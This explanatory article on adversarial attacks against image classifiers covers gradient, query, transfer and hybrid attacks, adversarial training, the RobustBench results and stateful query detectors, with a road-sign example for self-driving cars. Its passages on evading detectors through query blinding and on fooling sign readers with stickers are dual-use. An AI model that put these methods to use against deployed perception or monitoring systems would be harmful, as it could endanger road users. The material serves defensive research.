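# Why defenses built for white-box or black-box attacks can fail against gray-box and hybrid attacks

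## What an attacker can know about a model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against them. In one family of attacks, the attacker makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a trained model already in use gives a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. According to a taxonomy of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. Anyone who builds a defense has to assume a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A defense may hold under one threat model and fail under another, and researchers make widely different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

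Suppose a car uses a neural network to read road signs from camera images, and four people want the network to misread a stop sign. A former engineer at the manufacturer still has a copy of the network's weights, the numbers that training produced. A stranger who has bought the same car can show it signs and note what it reports, but knows nothing else about the network. A supplier knows the network's design or has the photographs used to train it, but doesn't have the weights. A hobbyist has downloaded a similar network, designs a sticker that fools it, and then improves the sticker by testing it on the car.

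The engineer can mount a white-box attack, which uses the model's architecture and parameters. The stranger is limited to a black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's internals. The supplier has partial knowledge of the model and can mount a gray-box attack. The hobbyist's attack is a hybrid because it combines information from a similar model with the car's own outputs.

### What counts as a successful attack

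Write f for the model, x for the original image and δ for the change that the attacker adds. A large change would be obvious to any human who looked, so studies set a limit, the perturbation budget, written ε. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, an attack on driving models, give the usual condition for fooling a classifier, a model that sorts images into classes:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

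The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the ordinary geometric length of the whole change, and L0 counts the pixels that changed. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most four steps. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a photograph that a standard network labeled a robin with 98.23% confidence and then misclassified after a change within this budget. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

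Many driving models have no classes. They output a number, such as a steering angle, and almost any change to the image will shift that number a little. The condition therefore needs an error threshold, t:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| > t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a change too faint to see moved the predicted angle from 0.1° to 21°. An attack's success rate depends heavily on the threshold t, so rates from two steering studies are comparable only if their thresholds are. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.3, partly because an error of that size would carry the car well off its path. The success rates of all five attacks they tested began to fall once the threshold reached 0.3. Zhang and colleagues report results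 at several thresholds, and at 3.5° their attack succeeded on 96.3% of images. But the average steering error on one of their three driving models was only 3.54°, so a reader who cares about errors of 10° would draw a different conclusion about that model.

Studies of defenses often report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempted adversarial examples that produce a wrong output the study counts as a success. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still gets right under a given attack. The two do not always add up to 100%. Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 signs correctly and an attack makes it misread 45 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if the study attacks only the signs the model had read correctly, and 55% if it attacks all 100 and counts every wrong reading.

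Both figures are for one attack at one budget. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested a defense that compresses and reconstructs each image before classification to try to remove the attacker's changes. With ordinary JPEG compression and attacks tailored to the defense, one classifier's robust accuracy was 5.19% at a budget of 4/255, 0.24% at 8/255 and 0.01% at 16/255. Even at a fixed budget, robust accuracy is only an upper limit on how well the model would do, since a better attack could lower it.

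A limit on how much each pixel can change suits an attacker who can alter the image file. An attacker who alters a physical road sign can make large, visible changes, but they have to fit on the sign and work at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting. NIST cites researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, object that most classifications of attacks go by knowledge and timing and leave out where the attack takes place, which is a serious gap for cars. A sticker attack can be white-box or black-box, so the threat model has to treat what the attacker can alter separately from what the attacker knows. A defense can be built on a wrong assumption about either.

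### The parts of an attacker's knowledge

An attacker can have one kind of knowledge about a model without having the others. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) sorts this knowledge into three groups: the model's internals, access to its answers, and data.

A model's internals are its architecture and its parameters. The architecture is the network's layers and how they connect, and many manufacturers are likely to start from a published one. The parameters are the weights and other values set during training. An attacker who has both can run an exact copy of the model on their own computer. An attacker who has only the architecture can't do that, but can use it to decide what kind of substitute model to build. The architecture is also hard to keep secret. *AESOP* (2026), an attack on systems that chain several models together, lists some of the ways it can leak: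 the system's response time, its documentation, and fingerprinting techniques that identify a model from its behavior.

Some systems return a score for every class, for instance 0.81 for "stop" and 0.12 for "yield", while others return only the final label. Scores are much more useful to an attacker because they show when a small change to the image has helped, for instance by lowering the score for "stop" from 0.81 to 0.80. The label stays "stop" until the attack has succeeded.

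Training data is mostly useful to attackers who lack access to the model's internals. They can use the manufacturer's photographs and labels to train their own model, which will tend to make similar mistakes. Part of the data, or similar data from elsewhere, may be enough.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the defense. An attacker can know the network thoroughly without knowing that a filter sits in front of it. An adaptive attack is designed with the particular defense in mind. Räber and colleagues define all their attackers by what they know about the defense. Their black-box attacker does not know that the defense, a compression step, exists, but may use the gradients of the classifier behind it, which most other researchers would call white-box access. NIST instead classifies adaptive attacks as white-box, reasoning that full knowledge of a system includes knowledge of its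 defenses.

### How the attacks work

Gradient attacks use the same machinery as training. When engineers train a network, they compute a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and adjust the weights in the direction that lowers it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image in the direction that raises the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image supplies that direction, since it indicates for every pixel value whether an increase or a decrease would do more damage. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

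x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the parameters and y the correct label. Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the loss were linear near x, no other change within the L∞ budget could raise it further. Each pixel contributes very little, but an image has tens of thousands of pixel values and their effects add up. The paper argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to work, and one of the networks it tested misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a targeted attack, the attacker flips the sign in front of ε to lower the loss for the class he wants.

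A single large step can overshoot, because the loss is not really a straight line. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the designers of FGSM wanted speed and did not aim for the smallest possible change. The remedy is to take many small steps and compute a fresh gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this type, repeats the update

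xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y))]

where α is the small step and Π is a projection, which pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step has carried it outside. Räber and colleagues use ten steps by default. Everything in the formula comes from the parameters and the architecture, the image and its label. The attacker never needs the training set.

PGD is also the basis of a defense. In adversarial training, engineers train a model on adversarial examples together with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) wrote the strong form of it as two nested problems:

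min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem, finding the worst change within the budget, and the engineer solves the outer one, finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. Because the worst change depends on the current parameters, the engineer has to recompute the adversarial examples throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. Other defenses only make the gradient useless to the attacker while the adversarial examples remain, which researchers call gradient masking.

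A query attack starts without a gradient and builds a substitute from the target's outputs. If the target returns scores, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two scores. The difference approximates one entry of the gradient. Repeating this for every pixel value is slow. The driving models of Deng and colleagues took 128 by 128 pixel images with three color channels, or 49,152 values, so a single gradient estimate would take about 98,000 queries. Practical score-based attacks therefore change many pixels at once, along random or carefully chosen directions.

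If the target returns only labels, small changes to the original image usually don't change the label, so the attacker has to start from an image that the model already gets wrong. The Boundary Attack, an early method of this decision-based type, moves that image toward the original in random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. The result is an image close to the original but just on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes. Later methods, such as HopSkipJump, need fewer queries because they use the labels of nearby points to estimate the boundary's orientation.

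Sources disagree on how many queries an attack needs. NIST says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, while *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a range of 1,000 to 100,000 from a 2019 survey. The difference probably reflects improvements in the methods. The number matters because queries take time and leave traces. A defense called stateful detection stores past queries and flags sequences that look like an attack in progress.

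A transfer attack requires few or no queries to the target. The attacker runs PGD or a similar attack on a surrogate, a model he owns that stands in for the target, and then presents the result to the target. This works surprisingly often. The explanation NIST reports is that different models trained for the same task learn partly coinciding boundaries between classes, so an image pushed across the surrogate's boundary has a fair chance of crossing the target's too. According to NIST, the odds also depend on the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. The drawback is that an attacker who relies on transfer alone can't find out whether the attack works before using it on the target.

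Mahmood and colleagues distinguish two ways to train the surrogate. In what they call a pure black-box attack, the attacker uses the training images with their original labels. In the other, the attacker replaces those labels with ones obtained by querying the target. The second surrogate imitates the target more closely, including the defense's effect on the labels, even if the attacker knows nothing about the defense.

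The table below shows what the attacker must know for each attack. It adapts the breakdown by Mahmood and colleagues and puts architecture in its own column.

| Attack | Parameters | Architecture | Training data | Scores | Final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack (FGSM, PGD) | yes | yes | no | yes, from the attacker's own copy | yes, from the attacker's own copy |
| Score-based query attack | no | no | no | yes | yes |
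| Decision-based query attack | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Transfer attack, surrogate trained on the original labels | no | helps | all or part, or similar data | no | no |
| Mixed attack, surrogate trained on the target's answers | no | helps | all or part | no | yes |

The table has no column for knowledge of the defense because all of these attacks can run without that knowledge, and an attacker who has it can adapt any of them.

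### The many meanings of "gray-box"

Gray-box covers everything between white-box and black-box, the two ends of the scale of attacker knowledge, and researchers have applied the term to attackers with little in common.

Under some gray-box definitions, the attacker has the training data but not the model. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) studies software that watches the messages on a car's internal network for signs of tampering, and its gray-box attacker has a different detector trained on the same data. At least one review of the field also defines the gray-box attacker as having the training data but neither the architecture nor the parameters. Other definitions do the reverse. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), a study of models that recognize radio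 transmitters by their signals, the gray-box attacker has the model but not the dataset. Guo and colleagues allow either the architecture without the parameters or similar training data without the weights.

Other definitions depend on how much of the model the attacker knows. Developers often take a backbone, a large pretrained network that someone else has published, and tune it for their own task. The gray-box attacker in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* knows the backbone and some details of the tuning. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) give the attacker gradients of the backbone but not the parameters of the module that turns its output into a planned path, although their introduction describes gray-box attackers as unable to see the weights. Sun, Li and colleagues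 (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, give the attacker the architecture and weights of the whole driving model, or of a representative one, and withhold only its live outputs and the planned route. Räber and colleagues instead limit access to the defense. Their gray-box attacker can run images through the compression step but cannot compute gradients through it.

The gray-box label covers attackers with different abilities. An attacker with all the weights can run PGD on the real model, as the former engineer can in the road sign example. An attacker with only the training data has to train a surrogate and hope that attacks built on it also work on the real model. In one of the intrusion-detection study's comparisons, the attacker's detector and the car's detector were trained on the same recorded traffic. Gray-box results fell between the white-box and black-box ones overall, but some attacks that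 worked well with full knowledge became much weaker, and in a few pairings the altered messages were easier to detect than the unaltered ones. A claim that a defense "resists gray-box attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these attackers the defense was tested against.

Sources disagree even on what counts as white-box. NIST counts training data as part of full knowledge, so in its taxonomy an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data is gray-box. Mahmood and colleagues don't require training data for a white-box attack. Their definition better matches how attacks such as PGD work. PGD doesn't use the training set, so an attacker who has the model and its parameters can compute the same adversarial examples with or without it. Once the weights are out, a defender should not expect keeping the data secret to help.

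### Partial knowledge and combined methods

"Gray-box" describes what an attacker knows, and "hybrid" describes how the attacker uses that knowledge. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together. The hobbyist with the downloaded network has no inside knowledge of the car, so by most definitions he is a black-box attacker. His attack is still a hybrid, because he uses the downloaded network to choose which changes to try and the car's responses to see which ones work. The mixed attack in the table combines data and queries, and Mahmood and colleagues class it as black-box too.

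*AESOP* shows how an attacker with partial knowledge may move from one method to another. The attacker uses public information about the architectures in a system to decide where an attack would do the most damage, then uses gradients from a surrogate model of the same family to compute the change to the input. If the system uses custom architectures, the attacker has to probe it instead of looking up the specifications. If no close surrogate exists, the attacker can use queries in place of the surrogate's gradients, but this makes the attack slower and noisier.

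The supplier in the road-sign example has the same choice. If she trains a surrogate on the manufacturer's photographs, uses it to design a sticker and stops there, her gray-box attack uses a single method, transfer. If she then buys the car and adjusts the sticker based on the car's output, the attack becomes a hybrid, although she knows no more about the model's internals than before.

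## The case for defending against an attacker who knows everything

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and a key is short and easy to change. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put the rule as "the enemy knows the system". An enemy can learn the design by bribing an employee, taking apart a captured device, or running its software under a debugger. If the cipher depends on a secret design, an army may have to replace its equipment once that design leaks.

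A network that reads road signs may be even harder to keep secret, because the manufacturer has to put a copy of the weights in every car that runs the network on board. A skilled buyer can take as long as he likes to extract them. A neural network also has nothing that works like a key. The weights come closest, but to change them the manufacturer has to train and test a new network. That network may share many of the old one's weaknesses, since adversarial examples often transfer between models trained for the same task. A designer who follows Kerckhoffs would therefore assume that every attacker knows as much as the former engineer who kept a copy of the weights.

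Assuming that an attacker knows everything can be useful even if few attackers ever do. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) present a defense against white-box attackers, though they say real attackers can't get white-box access. They consider white-box attackers the most effective kind, and therefore a good test of a model's robustness.

### The ordering argument

In theory, a defender who can stop the white-box attacker has stopped the others too. Let B be the set of attack procedures open to a black-box attacker, G the set open to a gray-box attacker, and W the set open to a white-box attacker. Someone who has the weights can run a private copy of the model, send it queries and look only at the answers. He can do anything a black-box attacker can do, simply by ignoring the rest of what he knows. The sets are therefore nested:

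B ⊆ G ⊆ W

Write R(a) for the model's robust accuracy under procedure a, with the same images and the same perturbation budget throughout. The attacker wants R(a) to be as low as possible, and the minimum over a larger set can't be higher than the minimum over a smaller set inside it:

min over a ∈ W of R(a) ≤ min over a ∈ G of R(a) ≤ min over a ∈ B of R(a)

Suppose engineers prove that no white-box attack can push robust accuracy below 60%. A white-box attacker could also carry out any gray-box, black-box or hybrid attack, so the proof covers those too, and the engineers don't have to guess which kind of attacker they will face.

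The nesting holds exactly only if the white-box attacker has everything the gray-box attacker has, including any training data. In principle the weights would be enough, because an attacker who has them could try every allowed change to an image. But a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so the number of possible images has nearly 3,800 digits. Real attackers have to search selectively, and they can miss changes that would fool the model.

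This is the weak point of the argument. The inequality compares the best possible attack in each set, while an experiment measures only the attacks that the researchers ran. If T is the set of white-box attacks in a study, then

min over a ∈ T of R(a) ≥ min over a ∈ W of R(a)

A model might keep 60% robust accuracy under every attack in T but fall to 35% under a simple query attack that the researchers left out. This wouldn't contradict the ordering argument, because the query attack also belongs to W, but the study's 60% would overstate the model's accuracy against a black-box attacker. The case for white-box defense therefore depends on a training method that works against the whole set of allowed changes and a test that comes close to the true minimum accuracy.

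### Training against the worst case

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Aleksander Madry and colleagues define S as the set of all changes an attacker may make to an image. Their min-max problem is to minimize ρ, the average loss when the attacker makes the worst change in S to every image. Because ρ does not depend on how the attacker finds that change, a low ρ protects against every method at once. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, ρ also limits how many images the attacker can make the network get wrong. When the network gets an image wrong, it has given the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of images the attacker can make it get wrong is therefore at most ρ/0.69. If ρ is 0.07, that is at most about 10% of images, whatever the attacker knows.

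One round of strong adversarial training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands, to find a change within S that makes the loss high.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images in place of the originals.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, then start again with the next batch.

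The second step is the doubtful one. The loss has many local maxima, and PGD climbs to a nearby one. If PGD regularly stopped at low ones, the network would learn to resist weak attacks, and the engineers would underestimate ρ. Madry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. They called this a conjecture and acknowledged that there might be points with much higher loss that gradient methods don't find.

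Madry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attacks they tried and 64% under black-box transfer attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 89% under white-box attacks and 95% under black-box attacks. Accuracy was lower under white-box attacks on both datasets, as the inequality predicts for the best attacks. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images, because the boundary between classes has to be more complicated. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) likewise found that models hardened against strong white-box attacks resist black-box attacks better.

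### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defense choose the attack, step size and number of steps, and a poor choice makes the defense look stronger than it is. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that leaves the tester nothing to tune. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are versions of PGD that set their own step size and differ in their loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. Square Attack is a score-based query attack that changes random square patches and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks.

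A white-box test should include the query attack because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and rely on queries instead, and would do so if gradient masking had made the gradients useless.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, adopted AutoAttack as its test. According to the abstract of *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, a large study with AutoAttack had found the defenses less robust than almost all the original evaluations reported. The project's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, gives an example in which a defended network classifies 46 of 50 images correctly. A plain PGD attack reduces that to 29, the first part of AutoAttack to 27, and the second part to 26. If the tester had stopped at PGD, the reported robust accuracy would have been 58% instead of 52%.

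The RobustBench leaderboard accepts a defense only if its gradients are generally not zero, its output involves no randomness, and it doesn't run its own optimization on each input. The organizers set these rules because defenses that break them often just make gradient attacks harder. Because designers could tune a defense to AutoAttack, RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

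Some of these corrections are large. One defense, which adds a block to an adversarially trained network, had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, the figure fell to 64.20% when the test also included adversarial examples computed on the network without the block. That network has 66.56% robust accuracy on its own, so the block may have made it slightly less robust. Another defense fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, largely through repeated runs of Square Attack. In both cases, information from outside the standard gradient attacks lowered the figure, which is a kind of failure that the inequality's condition allows for.

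AutoAttack seems to be much more accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, a newer attack from 2024 lowered the best model's accuracy under attack from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench. One small CIFAR-10 network has a certified defense, meaning a mathematical proof guarantees a minimum accuracy under attack, in this case 32.24%. AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so it overstates the network's robustness by at most 0.4 points. Researchers still rely on AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark.

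The table gives the best results on RobustBench. The two rows for April 2026 come from the leaderboard's website, and the other two come from the project's documentation, which last changed on March 31, 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model on clean images | State of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
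| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | April 2, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | March 31, 2025 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | April 3, 2026 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | March 31, 2025 |

The ImageNet list is old and incomplete. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, a result missing from the documentation.

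Strong adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an undefended network gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0% under attack. The adversarially trained Madry network now scores 44.04% under attack, close to the 46% that its designers reported. An old copy of the site shows that the best score had reached 65.87% by late 2020. The current leader dates from 2024, and nobody had displaced it by April 2026, either because progress has slowed or because fewer people submit models. It still gets more than a quarter of the images wrong under attack, even though the task has only ten classes.

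### What the protection costs

Most images a car sees are not under attack, and adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture, the defended models lost on average 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the L∞ budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. With exact architecture matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. A network whose accuracy drops from 96% to 88.4% makes almost three times as many mistakes on ordinary images.

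The averages include many old models, though, and the best recent ones do better. The leading CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the undefended network on the same list. That gap understates the accuracy lost by defending, because the leading network is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. Bunzel's best undefended reference reaches 99.50%. Some designers combine a defended network with an ordinary one, and one such model has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy.

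Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attacks happen. The leading network would make fewer mistakes overall than the undefended one if attackers altered more than about 1.5% of the images, based on the leaderboard's figures. The threshold is about 7% when the comparison is with the 99.50% model, assuming that model fails on every attacked image. Few cars will be attacked that often. But this calculation treats all mistakes alike, and an attacker can choose the stop sign at the busiest junction. A manufacturer who cares mostly about the worst mistakes could reasonably accept a small loss of clean accuracy, though a loss of 8 percentage points would be much harder to justify.

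Adversarial training can make a network worse at classifying images in fog, which matters for driving. In another example from the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of images in heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. According to the documentation, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image corruption. But an average doesn't show how well a network performs in fog, so a manufacturer would have to test each condition separately.

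Training also takes a lot of computation. If PGD takes ten steps, each image needs ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. The best results need even more. For example, the billion-parameter ImageNet network trained on a billion images. Some methods need less computation, and four of them reach between 41% and 45% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, about as much as the Madry network but almost 30 points below the leader. The manufacturer has to train the network only once, whereas a larger network needs more computing power in every car. Extra data can partly make up for a smaller network. One fairly small network reached 58.50% after training on 100 million synthetic images, ahead of many larger ones.

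### Protection only within the budget

All of these figures depend on S, the set of changes the researchers allowed. Enlarging S gives the attacker new options and removes none, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. At an L∞ budget of 128/255, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray. No classifier can then exceed 10% robust accuracy on ten equally common classes, because every input is identical. We can't tell from a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 how quickly a model's robust accuracy falls toward 10% as the budget grows.

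A robustness guarantee depends on the kind of change the attacker can make, as well as its size. On CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each, which is well within an L∞ budget of 8/255, or a single value by about 127/255, which is far outside it. The L∞ budget also allows changes that the L2 budget doesn't, since changing every value by 8/255 uses more than three times the L2 budget. A guarantee for either budget therefore doesn't cover the other.

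A sticker on a road sign falls outside both budgets. A black sticker on a white letter can change pixel values by almost the whole range, about 32 times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, across a patch of the image. A network could have perfect robust accuracy within that L∞ budget and still misread the sign.

Some evidence suggests that robustness extends beyond the changes used in training. The billion-parameter network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* was trained only against L∞ changes, yet it beat the best earlier L∞-trained models by about 14 points against L2 attacks and by about 13 against attacks limited in L1, the sum of all the changes. Meymani and Razavi-Far vary the size of the change during training so that the defense doesn't fit one budget too closely. For some of their networks, they draw it at random between roughly 3/255 and 23/255. But both studies concern changes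 with a small norm, and neither shows that a network will withstand a sticker.

Supporters of the white-box view can reply that the min-max problem applies to any set S of allowed changes. Engineers who worry about stickers can include them in S and train against the worst one they can find. They would need to search over position, shape, color and lighting, and PGD's success on faint changes doesn't guarantee that such a search would find the worst sticker. They would also have to think of stickers in advance, as would anyone defending against a black-box attacker, because a defense tested only on faint changes is untested against stickers no matter what the attacker knows.

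## The case for defending against an attacker who cannot see inside the model

White-box defense lowers accuracy on clean images even if no attacker ever gets the weights. Many companies never release them, and outsiders see only the model's outputs because it runs on the company's servers or is sealed inside a product. Supporters of black-box defense argue that a defender should use this advantage. An attacker limited to the procedures in B may be unable to push robust accuracy as low as one who can choose from all of W, so a defender who only has to stop attacks in B may be able to keep more clean accuracy. The defender can also make B smaller by limiting queries, hiding scores or closing accounts, though these measures don't affect an attacker who has a private copy of the model.

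### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams therefore give adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also got data from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the few others that the researchers examined used tricks known for decades.

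This evidence has gaps. An attacker who used gradients well would produce a page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, and that page would not be among the 9,000. An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)," on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues' stronger argument is that real attackers choose whatever takes the least effort overall, and counting queries leaves out much of that effort. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defense that works only against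 attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also note, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, that academics often study models in isolation, while in practice a model is one part of a larger system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor queries. If so, a defense that watches for suspicious queries would have nothing to detect. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes another possibility, in which attackers try random variations and keep the ones that work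 best. This is a query attack that can do damage without gradients.

All of these examples come from spam, phishing, malware and network intrusion, where many attackers want to make money at scale with little effort. Someone who wants to cause one crash may be willing to put far more work into a single adversarial example.

### Detectors that remember past queries

A stateful detector is based on the assumption that ordinary users send varied inputs, while an attacker refining an adversarial example sends many that are nearly the same. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes three parts of such a defense: a feature extractor that reduces each query to a short description, a store of past queries, and a similarity threshold. If a new query is too close to a stored one, the defense responds,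 for instance by rejecting the query or banning the account.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early stateful detector for CIFAR-10 images. A small network turns each image into 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to an image and a rotated or brightened copy of it. The detector computes the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbors among the user's stored queries. If that average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and deletes the stored queries. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger an alarm if sent in random order.

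They then designed an attack, called query blinding, on their own detector. To get the label of an image x without sending x, the attacker sends an altered version that looks different to the detector but should still get the same label. He then treats the answer as the label of x. The alteration can be simple, such as a change in brightness. The best one came from an auto-encoder, a network that redraws images, which they trained to produce versions that differ from one another but keep the original's class.

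The table shows some of their results. The NES attack estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at random points near the current image. All the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class except the hybrid, which targeted the next most likely class.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
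| NES, blinded with small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, blinded with the auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary Attack, blinded with the auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Hybrid, with a surrogate trained on the target's answers | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can raise an alarm, so it can catch an attacker at most once every 51 queries. It caught the unmodified attacks at almost exactly that rate. With the auto-encoder, NES made about 138 queries per detection, but it still needed 97 new accounts for one adversarial example.

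An attacker with only one account could wait for the service to delete its stored queries, but if the service keeps them for 100 hours, waiting 97 times would take more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones by submitting random images. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $1,500 at the cloud prices of the time, compared with about $20 without the defense. That price would be too high for a spammer who needs thousands of examples, but it wouldn't necessarily stop someone who needs only one. Researchers have since found ways to evade detectors that rely on similarity.

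### Catching more attackers means more false alarms

A looser threshold catches more attackers but also flags more ordinary users. Hooda and colleagues worked out this trade-off for a simple detector that rounds each of an image's d pixel values to the nearest whole number, on an arbitrary scale, and raises an alarm when two images round to the same result. Rounding divides the possible images into a grid of cells, and each ordinary image is supposed to have its own cell. The false-alarm rate, α, is the chance that an ordinary image falls outside its cell.

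An attacker takes an ordinary image and adds random noise with standard deviation β to every value. The detector misses the new query if even one value rounds differently. A value that starts in the middle of its cell, where escape is hardest, stays inside with probability q = 2Φ(1/(2β)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All d values stay inside with probability qᵈ, so

detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − α)(1 − qᵈ)

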